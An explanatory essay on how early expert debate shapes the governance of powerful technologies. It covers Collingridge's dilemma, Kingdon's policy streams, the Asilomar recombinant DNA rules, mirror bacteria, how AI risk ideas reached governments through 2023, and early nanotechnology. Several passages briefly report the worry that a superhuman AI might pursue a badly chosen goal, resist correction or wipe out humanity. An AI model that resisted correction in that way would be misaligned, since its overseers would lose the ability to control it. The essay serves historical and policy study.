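# How early policy discussion shapes the governance of powerful technologies before a crisis

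## Why the timing of governance matters

Technology governance covers the laws, standards, funding decisions and voluntary codes that governments, companies and researchers use to steer a technology's development and use. The stakes are highest for transformative technologies, which people expect to change an economy, a balance of power or human life as much as electricity or nuclear weapons did. Specialists debated rules for nuclear energy, recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), nanotechnology and advanced AI before most voters or legislators took an interest. Whether such early debates have any effect depends heavily on timing, because a technology is easiest to change when people know least about what it will do.

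### The dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge set out this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) traces the argument to two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. Both conditions are seldom met at the same time. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the book's explanation that early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

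Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have changed its design or use fairly easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time later generations could see these harms, changing the car meant changing many other things that depended on it.

Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment. Social scientists use a broader term, path dependence, for the tendency of an early choice to become harder to reverse as others build on it. This happens with rules as well as machines, since companies and courts adapt to a legal definition once it exists. Genus and Stirling describe a version that Collingridge found in energy planning and called the "hedging circle". Planners add supply in case demand grows, consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the rise in demand then seems to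 confirm the forecast.

Collingridge had little hope for better forecasting, so he recommended "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy's objection seems right: corrigibility costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought nobody could know in advance. Someone who was completely ignorant of the consequences might as well choose at random, but ignorance is rarely complete. Croy points out that someone assessing the electric car in 1990 could foresee far more than someone assessing the car in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, so the dilemma is easy to apply to almost anything.

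The historical record also counts against the strongest reading. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, and sorts the successes by type. Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing a known pollutant. With others, such as nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers and regulators can build precaution into the equipment and operating routines. Risks that arise during research, before anyone deploys a product, have also been easier to manage.

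Nuclear power's safety record is awkward for Collingridge, who thought the technology was the strongest example of his dilemma. Parson puts the eventual death toll of the 1986 Chernobyl accident at roughly 4,000, compared with about 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. Death counts omit other harms, such as the 2011 evacuations at Fukushima, but the comparison shows that people can control a technology whose dangers they only partly understand. Parson expects more difficulty when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, or when the danger depends on how people and governments respond to it, and both are true of general-purpose AI.

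Another objection is that governments were involved from the start. In *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis, Doezema and Frahm (2023) attack what the scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls the "law-lag narrative", in which technology advances first and lawmakers try to catch up. They list the national AI strategies, tax breaks and research grants that governments had produced since at least 2017. They also count at least 26 delegates with ties to large technology companies on the European Union's 52-member expert group on AI. On this view, much of the early governance of AI consisted of promoting it. This is a fair correction, but the dilemma remains, because a government that funds a technology in its first years cannot foresee the consequences much better than anyone else.

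### How a proposal reaches the agenda

Collingridge explains why early control is hard and late control expensive, but not why a government that has ignored a problem for years suddenly acts on it. The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an answer in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. His multiple streams framework starts from a view of organisations that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, trace to the "garbage can model" of 1972. In this view, officials have little time and unclear preferences, and the people taking part keep changing. Problems, proposals and politics therefore develop as three separate streams, and a solution does not necessarily follow from a problem.

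The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention, most of which never count as public problems. According to *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019), a condition usually counts as one only if the public finds it intolerable, government can do something about it, and people regard it as government's business. Statistics can slowly turn a condition into a public problem, but the change is faster after a focusing event, a sudden, harmful or alarming event that draws the public and officials to a problem at the same time. The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied such events as a subject in their own right. AI policy writers call a focusing event a "warning shot" when it reveals a larger future danger without itself being a catastrophe.

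Events of this kind raise an issue's salience, which is the weight people give it compared with other issues. Salience differs from opinion, because someone can favour strict rules for a technology for years without that view ever affecting their vote. Framing an issue means presenting it so that some causes, harms and remedies seem relevant and others do not. Perry and Uuk give the example of access to transport for disabled people. If officials treat it as a transport problem, special vans are enough, but if they treat it as a civil rights problem, the city has to rebuild its buses and subways.

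In the policy stream, civil servants, academics, legislative staff and interest groups draft proposals and try them out on one another, over lunch as well as in hearings. In a passage reproduced on the University of Utah page *Garbage Can*, Kingdon compares the result to the "primeval soup" in which molecules floated before life began. Ideas combine, fade and come back, and a long "softening up" accustoms people to them. Few proposals survive. According to the Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, they do better when they seem technically feasible and reasonable in cost, fit decision makers' values, and appeal to the public. Most early discussion of a new technology takes place in this stream, among people who have no power to enact anything.

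The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood, pressure from organised groups and changes of personnel. The changes can be small; Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) gives the example of a newly appointed judge.

A policy window is a short period in which a major policy change is politically possible. It opens when the three streams meet, which Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say requires three things at once: close attention to the problem, a workable solution, and policymakers with both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Attention often moves on before anyone has designed a solution, so one usually has to exist beforehand. Most windows close without being used. For example, Bill Clinton made health care reform a priority of his 1992 presidential campaign, but the window closed when his administration failed to pass its bill.

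The streams also need someone to join them. Kingdon gave this role to the policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests time and reputation in getting a particular proposal adopted. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, quote Kingdon's own definition, "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". The work differs from stream to stream:

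- Among problems, entrepreneurs publicise figures and tell officials what an event means, since the facts of an accident do not settle whether it was a failure of engineering, of management or of law.
- Among proposals, they draft and redraft, and meet objections about cost and feasibility while few people are watching.
- In politics, they gather allies and win access to the officials who decide, and they watch for a change of mood or personnel that favours them.

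When a policy window opens, a policy entrepreneur presents a finished proposal as the answer to whatever problem now worries officials, though it may have been designed for a different one.

### Friedman's claim about crises

The economist Milton Friedman had published a blunter version two years before Kingdon, in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change", he wrote, and what people then do depends on the "ideas that are lying around" (reprinted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). He saw it as the job of like-minded thinkers to develop alternatives and keep them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable". Friedman wrote as an advocate of free markets and offered no test of the claim. Critics of free-market reform quote the same lines as an admission of how the reformers work,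 and neither side's use of them depends on the resulting policies being good.

People usually repeat the claim whole, but it has three parts, and they can fail separately.

The first claim is that crises cause change. Kingdon's framework supports only the weaker claim that a crisis can open a window for change, as can an election or a patient policy entrepreneur. Friedman's version is also hard to refute because it includes any crisis, "actual or perceived," and after almost any large reform one can find somebody who perceived a crisis.

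The second part is that governments in a crisis use ideas that already exist. Friedman and Kingdon agree on this, and Cairney and Zahariadis explain that attention moves too fast for officials to work out options from scratch. But the ideas need not come from the specialists who prepared for that crisis. An official in a hurry may take a rule from another industry or revive a bill that a colleague wrote for another purpose.

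The third part of the argument, that preparation decides which ideas win, is by far the least certain. A proposal can be available for decades and then lose to one that is cheaper or that suits whoever is in office at the time. Success stories cannot establish the claim because they leave out the prepared proposals that policymakers passed over in a crisis. A fair test has to count both, and the AI incidents of 2026 provide new cases because they also opened a policy window.

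### The policy process applied to AI

Perry and Uuk applied this body of theory to AI in 2019, when the literature on catastrophic AI risk already included proposals for moratoriums, treaties, university review boards and even global surveillance of rogue projects. Few authors had asked how a legislature would come to adopt any of these proposals, or how much of them would remain after adoption. Perry and Uuk proposed a research field, "AI policymaking strategy", to study that question, and went through the policy process stage by stage, from identifying a problem to evaluating the resulting law.

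Perry and Uuk argue that the type of policy shapes the politics around it. They compare two measures that might each reduce risk from AI. A basic income would provoke a national fight because it would move large sums between social classes. Safety standards for AI would mostly occupy regulators, experts and business, because the public seldom cares about regulation. The second prediction holds only while AI remains a minor issue for the public. Perry and Uuk had reason to think it would, since the dangers seemed remote and abstract and gave people little incentive to organise.

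In one of Perry and Uuk's examples, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the match served as a "Sputnik moment", especially in China. It drew attention to AI without demonstrating any harm, and Perry and Uuk warn that such events can encourage people to frame AI as an arms race. In another, campaigners against autonomous weapons got little press when they warned of armed quadcopters, but a great deal after they renamed the weapons "slaughterbots" and released a short film. Perry and Uuk leave open whether such tactics would help or harm the field in the long run.

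Perry and Uuk also suggest that people worried about extreme risks work on nearer-term AI problems first, to make contacts and be taken seriously before a policy window opens. The advice is sensible, but they did not test it on any case. Much of their article consists of questions for later researchers. It leaves out international governance, and they concede that political scientists have criticised the stage-by-stage model for lacking a causal theory.

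*Good governance as a response to discontents* analysed 49 AI policy documents that governments, international bodies, consultancies and other organisations in Europe and the United States issued between 2016 and 2018. Nearly all of them called for an ethical and legal framework. The documents were enthusiastic about ethics codes but wary of regulation. They often included warnings that regulation could stifle innovation, but hardly ever included such warnings about the codes. A government that urgently needed a binding rule would have found many statements of principle in these documents and much less legal text.

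### Explaining the past and predicting the future

Kingdon's framework explains past changes better than it predicts new ones. If a law passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem that worried people, a proposal that was ready and a favourable political mood. If it failed, the analyst can say that the streams never met. Neither outcome counts against the theory unless someone specifies beforehand how to tell that a stream is ready. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl also warn that scholars who mistake a metaphor for a model hold back the development of testable theories.

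Reviews of the literature support this. DeLeo and colleagues searched for English-language, peer-reviewed articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the main later accounts of the framework, and found 3,459. Only 334 had abstracts that mentioned applying, testing or examining the framework. This strict criterion probably misses some real applications, but even a generous correction would leave most of the citations as passing references. An earlier review, quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, found that analysts who share Kingdon's vocabulary "do not all share the same definition of concepts". In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) likewise judged that most of the empirical studies engage only superficially with wider policy theory.

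Another gap concerns new technologies. Health, governance, the environment, education, economics and energy account for 81% of the applications that DeLeo and colleagues classified. Technology is one of the sixteen fields, including agriculture and emergency services, that make up the other 19%.

An international network of scholars has responded by agreeing on common hypotheses and testing them in more countries. For now, the framework suggests that a proposal nobody has drafted will probably miss its policy window. It is much less useful for predicting when a window will open or which of several finished proposals will be adopted.

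## How the first experts define the problem and reach government

On highly technical subjects, specialists write most of the proposals available when a policy window opens. They first have to explain what the problem is, and their explanation can matter more than the proposal.

### Why officials turn to experts

The American political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of this influence. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal International Organization, wanted to explain how governments come to coordinate their policies on subjects as technical as whaling or the ozone layer. Part of his answer was the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

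- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, from which they work out what a policy would do
- standards for deciding which claims in their field are valid
- a common policy project, which they presumably pursue because they expect it to make people better off

Experts begin to gain influence when officials are unsure how something works and need someone to describe the process and the likely effects of interfering with it. Officials can use political rules of thumb to guess at a rival's intentions, but not to work out what a chemical does to the ozone layer. Haas thinks officials often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis disrupts their routine. A crisis also makes the politics less clear, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which course will keep them in power.

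The experts then interpret the problem by explaining its causes, working out who would gain or lose from each response, and sometimes telling a government what its interests are. If members of the community later take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem stays there after the crisis. Haas calls this last step institutionalisation.

Experts shape the remedies mainly by ruling some out. They can tell officials that certain options will not work, based on what they believe about causes, and the officials choose from what is left. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". The economist Herbert Simon observed that organisations tend to "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough without looking for the best one. This increases the experts' influence,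 because an official who satisfices is unlikely to look for options the experts left out.

Haas recognizes limits to experts' influence over governments. Officials may consult experts only to justify a policy they already want, or to share the blame if it fails. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, found that economists planning the post-war settlement got their way only on issues away from the main political fights. The atomic scientists who wanted international control of nuclear energy in 1946 were working on an issue at the center of such a fight.

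Researchers have illustrated the theory more often than they have tested it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the theory had not evolved much since 1992 and that most research on it consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. Such studies provide little evidence of how often governments ignore a united group of experts.

### Recombinant DNA: from a summer course to federal rules

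Biologists were debating genetic engineering before anyone could do it, and at first the debate covered much more than safety. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, starts the history in November 1969, when Jim Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith at Harvard isolated a single bacterial gene and used the occasion to warn the public about genetic manipulation of humans. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the biologist Ethan Signer taught a class about the therapeutic, eugenic and military uses of these techniques. He wanted a public discussion of who would decide how to use them, and on whom.

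One of Signer's students, Janet Mertz, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford in December 1970. She planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, the instructor, Robert Pollack, was appalled. He feared that a bacterium that lives in people might carry cancer genes out of the laboratory, and he contacted Berg to insist that the work stop. Mertz gave up the experiment, partly because she already had doubts about developing genetic engineering at all. But the profession took up Pollack's worry about infection rather than the broader concerns that Mertz and Signer held.

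Berg at first saw no real danger, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. He also knew that many biochemists entering the field treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions. In 1973 other researchers put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, and worried colleagues wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked Berg for advice.

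The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in the journal Science in July and usually called the Berg letter. Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting of scientists early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

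The signatories were what Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, and they did more than most. They defined the problem, proposed an interim remedy, and chose the body that would write the permanent one. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although many had protested against it.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should go ahead under containment. In their summary statement, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, gave two principles. Scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers proposed four levels:

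| Level of risk | Experiments it was meant for | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New types of organism that are unlikely to cause more disease or behave differently in nature | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
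| Moderate | A probability of making something with significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Negative air pressure, gloves, filters on vacuum lines, weakened host organisms |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The organisers put most weight on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and carrier DNA that cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. Airlocks fail when people are careless, and an escaped bacterium is much less dangerous if it cannot survive outside. The organisers said some experiments should not be done yet, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. They called their risk ratings interim and expected to raise or lower them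 with experience.

The NIH turned this outline into guidelines in July 1976, with physical containment levels from P1 to P4 and biological containment levels from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to verify the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The NIH could enforce the guidelines at universities by withholding grants, but it had no such power over private companies.

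When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings. The city council halted the riskier experiments while a board of residents with no expertise in the field studied the matter. After months of testimony, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council enacted these recommendations in February 1977, in the first local law of its kind in the United States. The case is good evidence that lay people can judge a technical dispute if they have time, but weaker evidence that they would have framed it as the scientists did, because the city had asked the board only about public health.

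Several members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to regulate the research nationally, but none passed. Meanwhile, experience with engineered bacteria was reassuring, and the NIH used the guidelines' amendment procedure to relax them from 1978, until most routine experiments needed little or no special containment. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reported hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years with no documented hazard to public health. But compliance was imperfect, and Yi recounts that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

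### Whether the scientists asked too narrow a question

The harshest critics of Asilomar object to its agenda more than to its rules. In 2015, when biologists proposed the conference as a model for gene editing, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the scientists at Asilomar had narrowed the question to the risks they knew best and then expected everyone else to defer to them. The organisers kept weapons and ethics off the agenda and invited nobody from the developing world. They also left out the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to assess it. After companies began selling genetically modified crops, farmers, consumers and governments fought for decades over the questions that the conference had left out.

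Senator Edward Kennedy had said much the same at the time, complaining that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The scientific community later added a few public representatives to the NIH's advisory committee, but Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha think this had little effect.

Some of this criticism goes too far. The three critics write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale was never discussed, but the organisers' summary warned of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and set the ten-litre limit for that reason. A broader meeting in 1975 also might not have prevented the fights over modified crops, which were partly about trade and the power of one company, Monsanto.

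Berg answers that the other issues were "still far in the future". His colleagues had three days to decide whether experiments that people were already planning could go ahead, and they expected to deal with the rest as it came closer. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out human gene therapy, but a weaker one for leaving out issues that were already current in February 1975.

The Asilomar meeting also left aside biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025), so the participants could assume that diplomats had dealt with the matter. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, which scientists outside it could hardly have known about. Members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme,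 according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) by the historian of genetics Matthew Cobb.

Stanford's patent application is more awkward for Berg. The university applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi finds that Berg knew of the effort before the conference. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. Stanford later claimed that holding the patent would help it enforce safe practice, but Yi sees little evidence that it did.

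The two sides also disagree about trust. Berg says the conference won the public's trust because the scientists raised the alarm against their own interests and let reporters watch them argue. He gives no survey evidence for this. Hurlbut wrote in Science in January 2025, in a passage reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that scientific self-regulation may have secured public acquiescence for a while but eventually produced "reactive distrust".

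The criticism and the defence can both be largely right, because the narrow question made the rules workable. Containment can be matched to risk only if people agree on what they are containing, and the participants could agree on escaping microbes far more easily than on eugenics. The rules were also corrigible in Collingridge's sense, since the NIH could easily loosen them as evidence came in. But nobody took charge of the questions that this narrow focus left out. Berg doubts that the model would work for embryo research or modified crops, where money and religious conviction make consensus harder. He also partly credits timing, since the scientists settled the issue in 1975, before a permanent opposition had formed.

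### The 2025 anniversary and mirror life

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy roughly tested the critics' alternative by bringing 300 people from six continents to Asilomar for four days. The participants included social scientists, activists, Indigenous representatives and many young researchers. Cobb, who attended, describes sessions on weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells, environmental release, and public involvement in biotechnology.

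The broader meeting covered much that the original had missed, but it could not reach comparable decisions. The organisers soon gave up on agreeing a position for each theme. Participants instead drafted separate statements called "entreaties", and the 27 that won the support of a tenth of the attendees were made public. Two of them, on using genetic engineering in conservation, set out the arguments on each side.

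The comparison is not quite fair, since the 1975 participants had a moratorium to lift and nobody in 2025 was waiting for a decision. Inviting a broad range of people did not guarantee that they would discuss every important topic either. Cobb noticed that the participants hardly discussed human embryo editing, gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population) or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though the organisers had explicitly proposed the last of these.

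One subject at the meeting, mirror bacteria, closely resembled the original problem. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but living things use only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are made of left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria both recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

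In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards a mirror organism, published a warning in Science against creating one. They judged that nobody could build one for at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe, but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. Entreaties from the 2025 meeting also stated that mirror life is not inevitable.

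As in 1974, the people closest to the work raised the alarm and defined the danger as a biological hazard, but they went further than Berg's group on the remedy. Participants at Asilomar assumed that the research would continue and discussed under what conditions, whereas the mirror-life scientists proposed not building mirror bacteria at all. Their proposal would disrupt little because no company, patient or laboratory yet depends on mirror bacteria, and Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control at this stage. He also expected evidence of harm to be scarce this early, and the case against mirror bacteria does rest on inference from how ordinary immune systems work. Cobb concludes that people should argue about a technology before it becomes a commercial reality.

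### How AI risk ideas travelled, 2014 to 2023

People worried about advanced AI knew the recombinant DNA story well. The researcher Katja Grace wrote a long case study of the 1975 conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk from AI. Grace examined, among other things, the scientists' fear of legislation, their legal liability, the small size of the field and the role of commerce.

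Grace's colleagues wanted to spread the idea that a machine more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal and resist correction. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this idea to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had just founded, then took it to AI researchers. At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the institute presented the worry as a set of research problems that ordinary computer scientists could work on. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for this research, and 37 projects received grants that year. At this stage the idea had reached laboratories and universities, but hardly any governments.

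The institute held its next large conference in January 2017, at Asilomar. Participants approved 23 principles for AI, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. The principles included warnings against an arms race in autonomous weapons and a call for strict control of systems that improve themselves. California's legislature endorsed the list in 2018 in a resolution with no legal force. Unlike the 1975 scientists, the AI researchers had no moratorium to lift, and no agency like the NIH was prepared to make their principles conditions for funding.

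Books continued to help spread concern about AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about one in ten. The following year, the British government wrote in its National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) whose goals differ from ours. Few voters would ever read the strategy, and it does not show that officials got the idea from Ord.

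Funders mattered because they paid people to turn the general worry into policy work. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Analysts there developed the idea that governments could influence AI through the supply of advanced chips. Several later took government jobs, including the founding director, Jason Matheny, who went to the White House. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of such chips to China. Rivalry with China would explain much of that decision even without the center's work, though its analysts had prepared some of the detail.

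Fellowships placed people inside government more directly. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from Open Philanthropy, paid the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023, Politico linked the network to proposals to license the most advanced AI models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing scheme the month before. Horizon describes its programme as nonpartisan, and the host offices assign the fellows' work. But a fellow who drafts a memo on AI still brings a view of which risks deserve attention, which is close to what Haas meant by institutionalisation.

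After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the same ideas reached a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No company paused, and no government required one to. But in April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied that they shared some of the letter's concerns. They called for a summit of world leaders instead of a pause.

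In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with leading academics. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded by assuring the public that his government was looking at the risk carefully, and about a week later he announced an international summit. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address.

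The summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, covered frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The hosts concentrated on deliberate misuse and loss of control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration stating that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test the models, the United States announced its own, and leading developers published their safety policies at the hosts' request. Government laboratories were taking up an idea that a philosopher's book had set out nine years earlier. ChatGPT and company leaders' willingness to sign statements probably explain most of the speed in the final year, although the leaders would have had much less to sign without the earlier work.

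### The charge that the experts crowded out present harms

Sociologists have treated the people who promoted these ideas as an epistemic community. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four ways its members form and spread their views: web forums and career advising, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. It describes how a student might join a university group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums, and take a job at a company that builds language models. By then the student's colleagues, reading and career advice all come from the same circle. Some of the community's funding also came from within that circle. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund financed many of its organisations, until his exchange went bankrupt.

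Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot judge the community's claims without understanding how its moral convictions have merged with its claims to knowledge. This is useful advice, but it applies to every epistemic community, because Haas included shared values in his definition. The AI group has more difficulty meeting his requirement of recognised expertise. By 2023 it included some of the most eminent people in the field, but other eminent researchers thought the danger was imaginary, and there was no agreed test to settle the question. Molecular biologists, by contrast, could feed a weakened bacterium to an animal and see what happened. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* raises a related worry, that the researchers escaped academia's bad habits by building an intellectual world outside the universities, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

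They also had rivals. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps, using one representative text for each. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments build a way to halt its development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to solve every material problem if regulators don't interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, wants affected communities to direct research and to be able to refuse harmful systems. The paper finds that each camp treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and that this narrows the options governments consider.

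Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for the three outlooks in policy. They connect critical scholarship like DAIR's with the EU's AI Act, and Andreessen's outlook with the second Trump administration's order to remove barriers to AI. They see President Biden's 2023 order as assuming that more computing power means more danger, because it used a compute threshold. A single text is weak evidence of what a whole camp believes, and MIRI is more pessimistic than most people who worry about extreme risks. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

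The political complaint is that one camp had far better access than the others. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems, and that a mainly technical research agenda could not answer the important questions. In *AI going rogue?* (2025), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil argue more bluntly that speculation about existential risk gets in the way of regulating the harms AI already does. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other signatories told Sunak that it had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affects most. On the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a similar point in London, asking whether the threat is not existential for an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty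 algorithm.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had already answered this kind of criticism when he published the extinction statement. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms and equally reckless to address only those. Some philosophers would drop the distinction between present harms and other risks. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, whether from a biased hiring tool or a system that escapes control. They acknowledge that people in the field often talk as if the field were narrower.

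Survey experiments have since tested whether hearing about extinction makes the public care less about other harms. Officials' time is a separate matter, because a two-day summit has limited sessions and seats. The complaint is therefore strongest for the Bletchley summit, where the hosts chose the subject and the guests, and weaker for legislation and executive orders. Biden's order covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models. European legislators kept the AI Act's rules on hiring, policing and credit when they added duties for general-purpose models.

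## How nanotechnology's early debate was displaced

Both sides of the dispute over AI stayed in the discussion, and each got some of what it wanted into the EU's AI Act. In an older dispute, over nanotechnology, one side almost disappeared from the discussion. A small group began discussing the field's long-term dangers in 1986. By 2005 the US government was spending over $1 billion a year on research it called nanotechnology, but practically none of that research, including the safety research, dealt with the technology that had worried the group.

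### What Drexler proposed

As a student at MIT in the 1970s, before he turned to nanotechnology, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed orbiting space colonies. The historian McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, calls people like them "visioneers", because they backed their visions of the future with engineering studies of things nobody could yet build. In 1981 Drexler published a paper arguing that chemists who learned to design proteins could make molecular machines, use those to make better ones, and eventually build objects to atomic specifications.

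Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) took the idea of building things atom by atom to general readers. The argument in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition, starts from the fact that atoms make up soil, air and water in one arrangement and ripe strawberries in another. Cells already do some of this rearranging. A ribosome, for example, joins amino acids into a protein in the order set by a strand of genetic instructions. Drexler expected engineers to redesign such machinery over several generations until they had "assemblers", tiny machines that could bond atoms into almost any stable structure. He called this nanotechnology, but that word has come to mean something else, so most people now call it molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing.

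Speed was part of the appeal. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated that a mature system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and that a factory could double its own capacity just as fast. GiveWell lists these figures in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a short study for the project that became Open Philanthropy, and says it did not fully understand many of the others.

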